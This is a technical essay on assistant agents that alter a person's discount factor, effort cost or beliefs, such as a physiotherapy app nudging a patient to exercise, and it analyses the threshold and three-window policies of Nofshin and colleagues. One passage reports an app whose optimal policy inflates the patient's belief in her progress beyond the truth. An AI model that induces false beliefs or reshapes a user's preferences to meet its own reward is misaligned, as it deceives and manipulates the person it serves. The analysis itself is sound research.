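# How an agent's power to change a principal's discount rate, effort costs or preferences alters incentives

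## The principal as a decision maker whose parameters can be changed

Designers of software assistants mostly treat the user as fixed, and try to learn what the user wants and provide it. But an assistant can also change how much the user values next month relative to today, how hard a task feels, or what the user wants. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions for reward, have modeled this kind of influence, and economists have older models of something similar. The person whose goals the assistant should serve is the principal, and the assistant is the agent.

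Suppose a patient with an injured shoulder has daily exercises to do. They are unpleasant, her shoulder will not feel better for weeks, and she skips them on most days. An app on her phone can remind or encourage her, and if it controls a motorised brace, it can also do some of the lifting. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022) formally models this case without the brace. The app in that model cannot do the exercises, so it can bring recovery closer only by changing what the patient decides.

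### The patient's decision problem

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Learning to Design Games* (2017) gives the standard definition, a list of five things ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states (how strong the shoulder is, plus a state for having quit). A is the set of actions (exercise or skip). P gives the probability of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. R gives the rewards, which can be negative. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay, so a low γ means impatience.

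A policy, written π, gives the probability that the decision maker takes each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. The value of a policy in a state is the average return from following the policy from that state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value.

One reward needs a name of its own. The effort cost, or burden, is the negative reward the principal feels each time she takes the demanding action. Suppose that each session costs the patient −1, that three sessions in a row are certain to bring a recovery worth 10 on the fourth day, and that skipping is worth 0. Write γ_P for her discount factor. The plan to exercise is then worth:

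- with γ_P = 0.9: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58
- with γ_P = 0.5: −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.125 × 10 = −0.50

The patient with the higher discount factor exercises and the other skips. Skipping is the best policy for someone with the second patient's discount factor, so she has not miscalculated. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) call an MDP like hers "maladapted" because even perfect planning with it never reaches her stated goal.

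An intervention is an action by the agent that changes a parameter of this problem, for one step or lastingly. Here, the principal would exercise if the agent raised γ_P from 0.5 to 0.6, which lifts the plan's value to 0.20, or if it halved the effort cost and left γ_P at 0.5, which lifts the value to about 0.38.

Her behaviour alone does not show which parameter makes her skip. A patient with γ_P = 0.9 who thinks recovery is worth only 3 values the plan at −0.52, and she skips too. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that data from a single environment cannot separate impatience from low regard for the goal. Observing the same person in several environments can help, though choosing the environments is a hard search problem.

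### An agent whose environment contains the principal

The agent has an MDP too. In the version by Nofshin and colleagues, its state consists of the patient's progress and her last action. The agent can do nothing, raise γ_P or reduce her effort cost. It receives a positive reward when she recovers and a negative one when she quits, and each intervention reduces its reward.

The two levels meet in the agent's transition probabilities. Write x for the agent's action, s and a for the patient's state and last action, and s′ and a′ for the next ones. The probability of moving from (s, a) to (s′, a′) is

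P(s′ | s, a) × π_P(a′ | s, x).

The first factor describes how shoulders respond to exercise, and the agent cannot change it. The second is the principal's policy, which comes from solving her own MDP with the parameters in place after x. In the example, if the agent does nothing, the shoulder never improves. If the agent raises γ_P to 0.6, the shoulder does improve, although it responds to exercise in the same way as before.

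The agent's planning depends heavily on an accurate model of the principal. Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, study a related two-level problem in which one party has a limited budget for altering another's rewards. They prove that if the first party plans for a standard discounter when the second looks only a few steps ahead, it can earn only a tiny fraction of what it would have earned with the correct model. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

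Nofshin and colleagues make some strong assumptions to keep their version manageable. An intervention's effect lasts only one step. The patient doesn't learn or get used to the app's messages. She plans perfectly with her own parameters, which the agent has to infer from tens to hundreds of interactions.

Other research on assistance has the same two levels, but the assistant cannot change the inner one. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a chess assistant that can occasionally overrule a player picks the move with the best expected result given how this player, rather than a perfect one, will continue. The assistant treats the player's weaknesses as fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which an assistant and a human receive the same reward but only the human knows the preferences behind it.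 Those preferences may vary from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist in the adaptive setting, where the sequence is not fixed in advance.

### Four ways to influence someone

Economists commonly assume that preferences, technology and information drive behaviour. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) derives three ways to influence behaviour from this assumption: offer incentives, make the outcome easier to achieve, or provide information. A fourth way is to change the parameters with which a person decides.

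Paying a decision maker adds an outside reward to the ones it already has. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024), a principal does this with a limited budget, and the agent then picks the policy that gives it the highest total reward.

Informing a person changes what they believe about the consequences of acting. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021), an informed party observes something the decision maker cannot and can send signals about it, but has no direct influence on the state. In practice, those who influence others often combine information with payment. In *Paying and Persuading* (2025), a sender who deals repeatedly with the same receiver starts paying only when information can provide no further motivation.

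Changing a decision maker's circumstances means altering the states, available actions or transition probabilities. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), for example, the decision maker procrastinates because he overweights immediate costs by a fixed factor β. A planner edits the network of tasks so that he completes the important ones and finishes, even though his β stays the same.

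The fourth way leaves the payments, the facts and the task alone and changes γ_P, the felt effort or (in models where reward functions can change) what the principal wants. If the patient is offered the same payments, information and exercises before and after the agent acts, and she chooses differently afterwards, her parameters have changed. The result depends on whose choices are tested. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when a designer intervenes on one member of a team, that member's new behaviour alters the environment the others face. Similarly, a change in the patient's parameters changes her physiotherapist's circumstances.

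### A badge, a picture of the future and a brace

Suppose the app awards a badge for each session. Yu and Ho list badges, along with virtual points and coupons, as rewards a website can add without changing the user's discounting. Nofshin and colleagues also use the badge as an example, but they treat it as an intervention on the patient's MDP, and they leave it to behavioural experts whether to reduce burden with a badge, a motivational message or cash. In their formulas, a badge worth 0.5 is equivalent to a session that feels 0.5 less unpleasant, because both change −1 to −0.5, but the test distinguishes the two. If the patient likes collecting badges and finds the exercises as tedious as ever, the app has added a reward, and she will probably stop when the badges stop. If the exercises have come to feel lighter, her effort cost has changed.

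It is harder to say whether imagining the future vividly changes a person's preferences or gives her information. Nofshin and colleagues treat "episodic future thinking", an exercise in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now, as a way to raise γ_P. But Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that a perfectly patient person can behave as if she were impatient. In their model, people estimate future rewards by imagining them, and the estimates are noisier for more distant rewards. A sensible person gives a noisier estimate less weight and relies more on the typical value for that kind of event. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, and the typical value is roughly zero, she acts on average as if she multiplied each future reward by 1/(1 + αt), where α measures the noise relative to how much such rewards vary. With α =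 0.1, a reward ten steps away counts for half. If the patient discounts for this reason, a clearer picture of her recovered shoulder would make her act more patiently by informing her, without changing her preferences.

Experiments with children support the idea that beliefs can be mistaken for impatience. In the marshmallow task, a child who leaves one marshmallow uneaten receives a second. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, found that how long young children wait depends on how reliable they believe their surroundings to be. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited about 734 seconds of a possible 900 in the baseline condition, but only 535 and 394 seconds in the two conditions where they had experienced failed commitments. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, five-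 and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner had promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure. These results don't rule out changes in discount factors, and Gabaix and Laibson expect poor foresight to exist alongside ordinary impatience. But a rise in patience after a message is, by itself, weak evidence that the message changed γ_P.

It also matters whether the belief an agent induces is accurate. Shin and colleagues let their app raise the patient's believed chance of making progress, for instance with graphs. If she puts that chance at 0.1 when it is really 0.7, the graphs are informative. However, the far-sighted patient in their simulations starts with a correct belief of 0.6, and as she nears the goal, the app's best policy is to raise that belief anyway, which makes it false. Models of Bayesian persuasion exclude this because their receivers understand how the information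 was produced, so the beliefs a sender can induce must average out to the receiver's initial belief. An agent that can raise a belief directly is changing a parameter, even if it uses a graph to do so.

The brace that carries half the load also changes −1 to −0.5. By the test, it changes her circumstances, because her exercise is now easier but the full one would feel as heavy as before. If half the load builds strength half as fast, she also needs six sessions instead of three, and at γ_P = 0.5 the plan is worth −0.83, which is worse than with no brace. Encouragement that made the full exercise feel half as hard would not add sessions.

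Economists disagree about how to classify nudges, the small changes in how a choice is presented that policy makers use to steer people. Kamenica counts some as technology, such as teaching drivers to open the car door with the right hand so that they turn and check for cyclists. Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, groups nudges and defaults with interventions that shift a person's taste, because they change what the person does at a given belief. Both seem right about their own examples. "Nudge" describes a style of policy, so the channel through which each nudge works has to be identified case by case.

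### Who shapes whom, and three questions

In principal-agent economics, the principal usually influences the agent, with an employer, owner or regulator designing the incentives to which the agent responds. In Ozbek's model, the principal delegates a choice to an agent with different tastes and can pay to move those tastes part of the way towards ones that suit the principal better. The best policy is always either to leave the agent's tastes alone or to shift them just far enough to change his decision, since any further shift costs money and has no effect on the decision. Yu and Ho likewise call the website the principal and its biased user the agent. Much of this mathematics also applies when an agent shapes the principal it serves.

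Ozbek can judge every policy by the payoff of the party doing the shaping. That standard is harder to apply to an assistant and a patient, because three questions need separate answers.

After a parameter changes, we can find what the principal will do by solving her MDP again. What the agent gains from the change depends on what its designers reward. The app in the paper by Nofshin and colleagues is rewarded when the patient recovers. The app in the earlier paper by Shin and colleagues receives +1 for every session the patient does and −1 for every session she skips, whether or not her shoulder recovers.

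The last question is whose standard to use when judging the result. When the app raises γ_P from 0.5 to 0.6, the patient takes up a plan worth −0.50 by her old discount factor and 0.20 by her new one, and neither MDP determines which value to use. Nofshin and colleagues say that only people who already have a long-term goal should receive such interventions, and that the agent must not change that goal. This makes the patient's stated goal the standard, and gives it precedence over her original discount factor.

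## How a changed discount factor or effort cost changes what the principal does

Nofshin and colleagues use a version of the patient's decision problem that is simple enough to solve with a formula. They call it the "chainworld" because its states form a line from the start of treatment to the goal.

### The chainworld

The states s₀, s₁, …, s_N represent the patient's progress, with s_N as the goal, a recovered shoulder. A separate state represents having quit. She cannot leave either the goal state or the quit state. Each day until she reaches one of them, she exercises or skips.

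A session has a burden b (a reward of −b) and moves her one state forward with probability p. Otherwise she stays where she is. Skipping takes no effort, but with probability ℓ she slips back a state, with a reward of −L, and with probability d she quits. In the first state she has no progress to lose, and her probability of quitting there, d₀, is at least as high as d. Recovery is worth G. Quitting has a positive value D, which could represent the relief of being done with the programme.

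Suppose she is k steps from the goal and exercises every day from now on. Call the value of this plan V(k), with V(0) = G. Then

V(k) = −b + γ_P × [p V(k − 1) + (1 − p) V(k)].

She pays b today. Tomorrow she is either one step nearer or in the same place, and γ_P discounts whichever value she then has. Collecting the V(k) terms on one side gives

V(k) = q V(k − 1) − b/z, where z = 1 − γ_P(1 − p) and q = γ_P p/z.

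Applying this k times and adding up the burdens as a geometric series gives the formula in the paper:

V(k) = qᵏG − b(1 − qᵏ)/(1 − γ_P).

The factor q is the average discount on one step of progress. It equals γ_P when every session works, and it is lower when some sessions fail, because failures add delay. With γ_P = 0.5 and p = 0.6, for instance, q is 0.375. The first term is the goal's value after discounting over all k steps. The second is the discounted effort of reaching the goal. Exercising forever would take a total discounted effort of b/(1 − γ_P), and reaching the goal spares her the fraction qᵏ of that.

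The earlier model by Shin and colleagues counts the goal's reward one step sooner, so its goal term has one fewer factor of γ_P. In the example below, this difference would make the patient start three steps from the goal instead of two.

The value of giving up, for a patient who has made n steps of progress and skips every day from now on, is

W(n) = wⁿW(0) + (1 − wⁿ)C,

where

- W(0) = γ_P d₀D/(1 − γ_P(1 − d₀)) is the value of skipping in the first state, where all she can do is wait to quit
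- w = γ_P ℓ/(1 − γ_P(1 − d − ℓ)) is the average discount on slipping back one state, counting only the cases where she slips before she quits
- C = (γ_P dD − ℓL)/(1 − γ_P(1 − d)) is what skipping would be worth on a chain with no first state, where she could keep slipping until she quit

### Why there is a single threshold

The principal's threshold is the point on the way to the goal after which she continues without help. Nofshin and colleagues state that the best policy in a chainworld is always to skip exercise up to some state and exercise in every state after it. They do not prove this, but a proof follows from the two formulas.

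V rises with every step towards the goal, because the goal is discounted less and fewer sessions remain. W never rises with progress. The patient is at least as likely to quit in the first state as in any other, and further along she also has progress to lose, so C is no greater than W(0). As n grows, W(n) moves from W(0) towards C. V − W therefore rises with every step and can change sign only once.

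That compares always exercising with always skipping, but she could also mix the two. Exercising past the crossing point only takes her further past it, and skipping before that point only takes her further back. So the rule "exercise past the crossing, skip before it" gives her the better of V and W in every state. No one-day departure from the rule improves on it, so it is optimal.

The argument requires only that the gap widens towards the goal, so it also applies to some richer models. Nofshin and colleagues give the example of a patient who becomes less likely to quit as she nears recovery. They connect this with the goal-gradient hypothesis in psychology, that motivation grows as a goal gets closer.

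### A worked example

Take the patient from the previous section. Every session works (p = 1), recovery is worth 10, a session costs 1, and stopping is worth 0. With sure progress q equals γ_P, and the value of exercising from k steps away is

V(k) = 10γ_Pᵏ − b(1 + γ_P + … + γ_Pᵏ⁻¹).

With γ_P = 0.5 and b = 1:

- one step away: 5 − 1 = 4
- two steps away: 2.5 − 1.5 = 1
- three steps away: 1.25 − 1.75 = −0.5

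The principal exercises only if she is within two steps of recovery. If the agent raises γ_P to 0.8, she starts from up to four steps away, where the plan is worth 4.10 − 2.95 = 1.14, but not from five, where it is worth 3.28 − 3.36 = −0.08. If the agent instead leaves γ_P at 0.5 and halves the burden, she starts from up to three steps away, where the plan is worth 1.25 − 0.875 = 0.38, but not from four, where it is worth 0.625 − 0.9375 = −0.31. With no burden, the plan is worth 10 × 0.5ᵏ from k steps away, which shrinks with distance but stays positive, so she exercises from any distance.

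| Steps to the goal | γ_P = 0.5, burden 1 | γ_P = 0.8, burden 1 | γ_P = 0.5, burden 0.5 | γ_P = 0.5, burden 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.60 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 2.68 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 1.14 | −0.31 | 0.63 |
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.08 | −0.66 | 0.31 |

Dividing V(k) > 0 by bγ_Pᵏ gives a more convenient version of the same condition. She exercises from k steps away when

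G/b > 1/γ_P + 1/γ_P² + … + 1/γ_Pᵏ.

The right-hand side is the threshold G/b must meet for her to start, measured in sessions' worth of effort. At γ_P = 0.5, the threshold is 2 from one step away, 6 from two, 14 from three and 30 from four. At γ_P = 0.8, it is 1.25, 2.81, 4.77, 7.21 and 10.26 from one to five steps away. Greater patience lowers the threshold, while halving the burden raises G/b from 10 to 20.

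### Patience against relief from effort

A higher discount factor gives more weight to everything in the future, including the sessions she has not done yet. When the goal is four steps away, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the goal's discounted value from 0.63 to 4.10 and the discounted burden from 1.88 to 2.95. Halving the burden instead leaves the goal's value at 0.63 and cuts the discounted burden to 0.94. The higher discount factor helps more here because the goal is further off than any of the sessions, so its weight grows by the largest factor.

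When the goal is very far away, slightly more patience makes the plan look worse to the principal. Eight steps away, the plan's value falls from −1.95 to −2.29 when γ_P rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the goal is still discounted almost to nothing while the effort of later sessions now counts for more. This does not change her behaviour, since she was already skipping.

The two interventions also differ in how far they can go. Shin and colleagues point out that γ_P cannot exceed 1, whereas nothing in the model limits a change in burden. At γ_P = 1, a patient starts from k steps away only if G/b exceeds k. A patient with G/b = 10 therefore exercises from nine steps away, but no change to her patience can get her to start from ten or more. Her burden, however, could fall so far that she came to enjoy the sessions, and she would then do them even if they brought her no nearer to the goal.

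Partial relief has much less effect. At γ_P = 0.5, each halving of the burden adds only about one step to the principal's limit, which is only eight steps even at a burden of 0.01. The agent would have to cut the burden to less than a third of its original size to match the effect of raising γ_P to 0.8.

So raising the principal's patience has more effect than reducing the burden when the goal is worth much more than the total effort and the principal mainly fails to look ahead. The effect is especially large close to the goal. One step away, raising γ_P by 0.1 adds 1 to the value of the plan, as much as removing the burden. Reducing the burden has more effect when the effort itself is the obstacle. The patient in the previous section, with γ_P = 0.9 and a recovery worth only 3, valued the three-session plan at −0.52. Perfect patience would raise that value to 0, which is no better than stopping,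 but halving the burden would raise it to 0.83.

Nofshin and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two extremely impatient principals (γ_P = 0.1). The first has a burden of 2, and only added patience in the last state before the goal can get her to act. The second has a burden of 0.3. Reducing that burden can get her to act from the first state, while added patience works only from the third.

Raising the discount factor and reducing the burden also reinforce each other. Halving the burden takes a patient with γ_P = 0.5 from two steps to three, but it takes one with γ_P = 0.8 from four steps to seven. An agent that tested each intervention alone would underestimate their combined effect.

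All of this assumes that stopping is worth nothing. If stopping has a delayed reward, greater patience can make it the better choice. Suppose that quitting is worth 9.9, that each skipped day leads to it with probability 0.1, and that the patient is one step from a recovery worth 10. At γ_P = 0.5, exercising is worth 4 and giving up 0.9. At γ_P = 0.99, exercising is worth 8.90 and giving up 8.99, so she gives up when she is more patient. The example is contrived, because few people value quitting almost as much as recovering, but it shows that greater patience doesn't always move the threshold away from the goal.

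### Telling impatience from burden

A second patient has γ_P = 0.8 and b = 3, compared with γ_P = 0.5 and b = 1 for the first. For her, exercising is worth 8 − 3 = 5 from one step away, 6.4 − 5.4 = 1 from two, and 5.12 − 7.32 = −2.2 from three. Like the first patient, she exercises within two steps of the goal and skips everywhere else, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behavior, even after watching both in every state for years.

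An agent choosing an intervention would want to know which patient it has, though. Raising γ_P by 0.1 makes the first patient exercise from up to three steps away instead of two, and has no effect on the second. Lowering the burden by 1 makes the first patient exercise from any distance, but the second only from up to three steps away.

Ankile, Ham and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of ambiguity in *Discovering User Types*. They solved a decision problem for many combinations of discount factor and confidence (the probability a person assigns to an action having its intended result) and drew a "behaviour map" showing which combinations lead to the same behaviour. They did not vary burden.

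In their version of the chain, where a person can keep exercising or drop out for a smaller reward, the map splits into low and high discount factors. Confidence generally doesn't affect what the person does, so it can't be inferred from her behaviour. Whether her discount factor is low or high can be inferred only because everyone on one of these maps faces the same rewards. If people also differ in how heavy a session feels, pairs like the two patients above can occur again.

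Another of their environments shows that behaviour need not change in one direction as patience rises. A person can reach a goal quickly through a costly wall or take a longer, free path around it. As the discount factor goes from 0 to 1, the choice switches twice. The least and the most patient people both take the longer path, so that choice alone doesn't show which they are. The very impatient avoid the wall because its cost is near and the goal is far, and the very patient avoid it because the delay barely reduces the goal's value to them.

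Economists have run into the same difficulty with deadlines. Someone who files her taxes on the last day may be a procrastinator, or she may be perfectly consistent and have waited because a later day could have been easier. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) considered an observer who knows the exact probability of completion on every day, in a setting where costs and benefits are drawn from the same distribution each day. They proved that even then, any pattern in which completion becomes no less likely towards the deadline fits any degree of impatience, given a suitable distribution of costs and benefits. Their result applies to people who foresee their own future choices either perfectly or not at all.

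Assumptions about the hidden costs can produce an estimate, but it may only reflect those assumptions. In one example, the person has no present bias, so the correct value of the bias factor β is 1. An analyst who knows the mean and variance of the payoffs but guesses the wrong shape for their distribution estimates β at anywhere from 0.561 to 0.819. Some of these wrong models fit the data so well that the analyst would have trouble noticing the mistake.

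Richer data can help separate a patient's discount factor from the burden. In the chainworld, an experimenter who could set the value of the goal, G, could find the smallest G that gets a patient to exercise from each distance. For the first patient, this is 2 from one step away and 6 from two steps away. For the second, it is 3.75 and 8.44. Dividing the larger value by the smaller gives 1 + 1/γ_P, which determines the discount factor, and either value then gives the burden. Real experiments would need many more observations because people are noisy. Heidhues and Strack consider an observer who also learns, in each period, how much the person would pay to keep the option of waiting. In their example, the observer learns almost nothing about β from five periods of such data, but can estimate it precisely from twenty if the long-run discount factor is already known.

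When stopping is worth 0, even perfect observation of an ordinary patient can't distinguish "the exercises feel twice as hard" from "recovery matters half as much". Her choices then depend on the goal and the burden only through G/b, so both changes lead to the same behaviour at every distance and every γ_P. Telling them apart requires either adding an outside reward of known size or asking her.

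### Principals who make mistakes

The principal in a chainworld plans perfectly with her own parameters, but Nofshin and colleagues call her boundedly rational because she may be unaware of what is holding her back or unable to change it. The assumption of perfect planning makes the threshold sharp, but it is certainly false of real patients, so the important question is how much changes without it.

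A common way to model mistakes is a softmax rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(Q/ε). Q is the value of taking the action now and choosing well afterwards, and a larger ε means more mistakes. Three steps from the goal, with γ_P = 0.5 and b = 1, exercising has a Q of −0.5 and skipping a Q of 0. With ε = 0.2 she exercises on about 8% of days, and with ε = 0.05 she almost never does.

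Even an 8% daily chance of doing a session can matter a great deal, because one successful session takes her past her threshold. If skipping carries no risk of quitting or slipping back, she has about a 91% chance of doing that session within 30 days without any intervention. If each skipped day carries a 10% chance of quitting, her chance of doing it before she quits is about 45%. A perfect planner with the same parameters would never do it. An evaluation that uses the perfect planner as its baseline would therefore credit the agent with progress that some patients would have made by chance without the agent.

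Nofshin and colleagues tested the same two error levels in simulation. Their agent assumed a chainworld and estimated its parameters as it went along. By the sixth attempt with each simulated person, the agent averaged −7.2 at the lower error level, compared with −16.0 for the best alternative method. At the higher level, it averaged −24.3 and the best alternative averaged −23.4, so the agent no longer had an advantage.

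They also let individual parameters fluctuate from day to day. Small fluctuations in the discount factor did little harm, but when the burden fluctuated, the chainworld agent did no better than the alternatives, even at the low noise level. They conclude that modelling burden well is particularly important. The value of quitting and the cost of losing progress also averaged at most 1, and with the same noise in either of those, the chainworld agent still earned much more than the alternatives. That is a fairer comparison than one with the goal, because the low noise level added or subtracted up to 0.5, which is a lot for average burdens of 0.2 to 1 but very little for goals worth 5 to 15.

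A principal who looks only a few steps ahead makes a systematic mistake, whereas softmax errors are scattered around the right answer. Nofshin and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis. Suppose the patient is three steps from recovery and considers only the next two sessions. At γ_P = 0.5, she values the plan at −1.5. Raising γ_P to 0.8 lowers that to −1.8, because she gives more weight to future effort but still doesn't count the recovery. No discount factor would get her to exercise, and neither would any reduction in effort cost that left the sessions even slightly unpleasant. She needs to be told about, or reminded of, the third step, even though her behavior looks just like that of someone with a low γ_P.

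### Principals who see the help coming

Interventions in the chainworld last one day, but the patient plans as if they were permanent. When the app raises γ_P to 0.8 for today, she evaluates the whole plan at 0.8 and doesn't account for its return to 0.5 tomorrow. In Heidhues and Strack's terms for present-biased people, she is naive, because she believes her future selves will share her current preferences. A sophisticated person correctly predicts what she will do later.

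For a sophisticated patient, the effect of help today depends on what she expects tomorrow. Suppose a patient is four steps away and the app raises γ_P from 0.5 to 0.8 for one day. A naive patient values the plan at 1.14 and exercises. A sophisticated patient knows that tomorrow, when she is three steps away and impatient again, she will skip. Today's effort of 1 would then achieve nothing, so she skips today as well. If she trusts the app to help again tomorrow, she exercises today, because from two steps away she can continue without help.

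Lowering the cost of effort has the same problem. If today's session feels half as hard with three steps to go, the plan is worth 0.38 to someone who thinks all the sessions will feel that way, but someone who knows that only today's will values it at −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 1.25 = 0, no better than stopping.

Expecting help can also lead a principal to put off work she would otherwise do now. Suppose a patient with γ_P = 0.95 is one exercise session away from a recovery worth 10, and learns that the session's effort cost will fall from 1 today to 0.5 tomorrow. Exercising today is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.50, while waiting is worth 0.95 × (9.5 − 0.5) = 8.55, so she waits. At γ_P = 0.5, exercising today is worth 4.00 and waiting is worth 2.25, so she exercises today. More patient people lose less by waiting for an easier day, so an agent that made the principal more patient and also promised to reduce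 her effort could lead her to postpone the work.

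## When the agent gains by intervening

Even when an intervention would get the principal to exercise, the agent will use it only if it gains by doing so under its own MDP. The agent designed by Nofshin and colleagues receives a reward when the principal reaches her goal, a penalty when she quits, and a penalty each time it raises her discount factor or reduces her burden. Because the effect lasts only one day, raising her discount factor for a week takes seven interventions, each with its own penalty.

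### Helping from three steps away but not from four

The patient from the previous section has γ_P = 0.5 and a burden of 1. Without help, she exercises when she is at most two steps from recovery. If the app raises her γ_P to 0.8 for the day, she exercises from up to four steps away. Suppose her recovery is worth 1 to the app, her stopping is worth 0, and the app's discount factor, γ_A, is 0.9.

From three steps away, the app has to intervene once. The patient does a session, finds herself two steps from recovery and continues alone. From four steps away, the app has to intervene today and again tomorrow. If each intervention costs c, helping her is worth

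- from three steps away: 0.9³ − c = 0.729 − c
- from four steps away: 0.9⁴ − c − 0.9c = 0.656 − 1.9c

With c = 0.5, these come to 0.23 and −0.29, so the app helps her from three steps away but not from four, even though it could have brought her to recovery from there. With c = 0.3, they come to 0.43 and 0.09, so the app helps in both cases.

Nofshin and colleagues define the agent's threshold as the point on the chain beyond which the agent gains more by getting the principal to her goal than by letting her quit. In the example, the threshold lies between three and four steps from recovery when c = 0.5, and farther from recovery when c = 0.3.

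The formula in their proof gives different numbers because it counts an intervention on every remaining day, including days when the principal needs no help. At c = 0.3, it gives help from three steps away a value of −0.08, so the app would abandon her there too. But their policy stops intervening once she can continue alone, so the formula should count only the interventions she needs. Their theorem still holds with this correction.

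The agent's threshold also depends on its patience. At c = 0.3, the app helps from four steps away only if γ_A is above about 0.865, and from three steps away only if γ_A is above about 0.67. An app that ignores rewards more than two days away would never help a patient three days from recovery.

An agent is less willing to abandon the principal if it incurs a penalty when she quits. If each skipped day carries a 10% chance that she quits, and the app loses 1 when she does, abandoning her is worth −0.47 to the app. Helping her from four steps away at c = 0.5 is still worth −0.29, but is now the better option.

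Nofshin and colleagues say that an agent whose interventions are costly waits until the principal is closer to the goal. In their model, however, only exercise brings progress, and a principal who needs help doesn't exercise without it. If she plans perfectly, she never gets closer while the agent waits, so it never helps her. Waiting makes more sense if she sometimes exercises by mistake, but it can take a long time. Under the softmax rule with ε = 0.2, the patient does a session from four steps away on about 0.7% of days, so the app would wait about five months on average for one, even if she never quit.

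### The three windows

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the agent's best policy divides the chain into three windows. Far from the goal, the agent does nothing, because no intervention works or the ones that work cost too much. In the middle, it intervenes. Near the goal, it does nothing again, because the principal continues alone. Any of these windows can be empty.

The proof is easy for the two outer windows. With or without an intervention, the principal exercises in one and skips in the other, so intervening only lowers the agent's payoff by c.

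Between these regions, she exercises only on days when the agent gives her help that works. Let U(k) be what it is worth to the agent to help her from k steps away until she can continue alone. When every session works,

U(k) = γ_A U(k − 1) − c.

Suppose stopping is worth 0 and U(k) is positive. Then γ_A U(k − 1) must be greater than c, so U(k − 1) is also positive. If helping is worthwhile from one state, it is therefore worthwhile from every state nearer the goal, so the agent has a single threshold and never has a reason to stop halfway. It also gains nothing by delaying worthwhile help, because the delay only discounts U(k). The same argument holds if sessions sometimes fail, although the numbers change. With a penalty for quitting, there is again at most one threshold, and if the penalty is large enough relative to c, the agent helps wherever it can.

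When both interventions work, the agent uses the one that costs less. Having both available can extend the middle window. Suppose raising γ_P costs 0.4 and halving the burden costs 0.2, but halving the burden works from three steps away and not from four. With only the first intervention, helping from four steps away is worth −0.10. With both, the app can raise γ_P today and halve the burden tomorrow, which is worth 0.656 − 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.08, so it helps.

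The model allows only one intervention a day. An agent that could use both interventions at once would get this patient to exercise from up to seven steps away. It would gain by doing so only if each intervention cost less than about 0.07.

Some designers cap how often the agent can intervene instead of penalizing each intervention. The chess assistant in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* can overrule the player on at most a set fraction of moves, on average. If the patient's app could intervene only once, helping her when she is four steps away would waste the intervention, because she would do one session and then stop at three steps away.

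### Principals who need the same help

Real patients are more complicated than chainworlds, so Nofshin and colleagues ask when an agent can plan as if the principal were a chainworld and do just as well. They call two principals equivalent if the same agent policy is best for both, once each state of one is matched to a state of the other.

Principals can behave alike without being equivalent. For example, the two patients in the previous section who both start two steps from the goal respond differently to a small rise in γ_P, so an agent that can cause that rise should treat them differently. Principals who behave differently can also be equivalent. A patient who always exercises is equivalent to one whose behavior no intervention can change, because the agent's best policy for both is to do nothing.

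Under this definition, the agent needs to know how far away the principal can be and still exercise without help, and how far away each intervention still works. This is easier than finding her exact discount factor and burden, because the agent can learn these distances by trying the interventions, even when her unaided behaviour fits many combinations of parameters.

The converse theorem is that if a three-window policy is the best one for helping some principal, it is also the best one for helping some chainworld principal. The proof constructs this chainworld principal by choosing parameters that match each of the policy's thresholds. For example, if γ_P = 0.5 and the goal is worth between 6 and 14 times the burden, the principal starts toward the goal from at most two steps away. If the goal is worth 10, an intervention that cuts the burden from 1 to between 0.33 and 0.71 extends this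 to three steps. The size of the effect on γ_P sets the remaining threshold in the same way.

The theorem is limited because a three-window policy contains only a few numbers, and a chainworld has enough parameters to match them. It doesn't establish whether real people have three windows. A patient whose pain fades before her shoulder has healed might need encouragement at the start, continue alone for a while, and need it again near the end, a policy that no chainworld leads to.

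Nofshin and colleagues show that several more realistic kinds of principal fit the model. The principal's progress can have many dimensions, such as joint strength and the ability to do daily tasks, as long as any two states equally far from recovery are also equally far from quitting. She can also have several independent reasons to quit. If skipping a day carries a 5% chance of quitting over a new injury and a 10% chance from lost motivation, the agent can treat these as a single chance of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

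They also consider interventions that backfire by lowering γ_P or raising the burden. The best policy is then never to use them, just as if they had no effect. Their theorem covers cases where either intervention backfires, but their proof assumes that both do. If encouragement backfires and burden relief works, the agent should still use the relief, and its policy still has three windows. The result also assumes that the agent already knows what its interventions do. An agent that is still learning would probably discover that a message backfires by sending it to someone and harming them.

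### Tests on simulated principals

Nofshin and colleagues simulated every principal in their experiments. They ran 200 trials of 15 episodes and randomly drew a new principal for each trial. Discount factors ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, and an intervention raised γ_P by 0.3 or cut the burden by 0.4. The agent did not know these numbers, so it drew random sets of parameters and kept the set that best fit the principal's behavior so far.

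They compared this agent with five alternatives:

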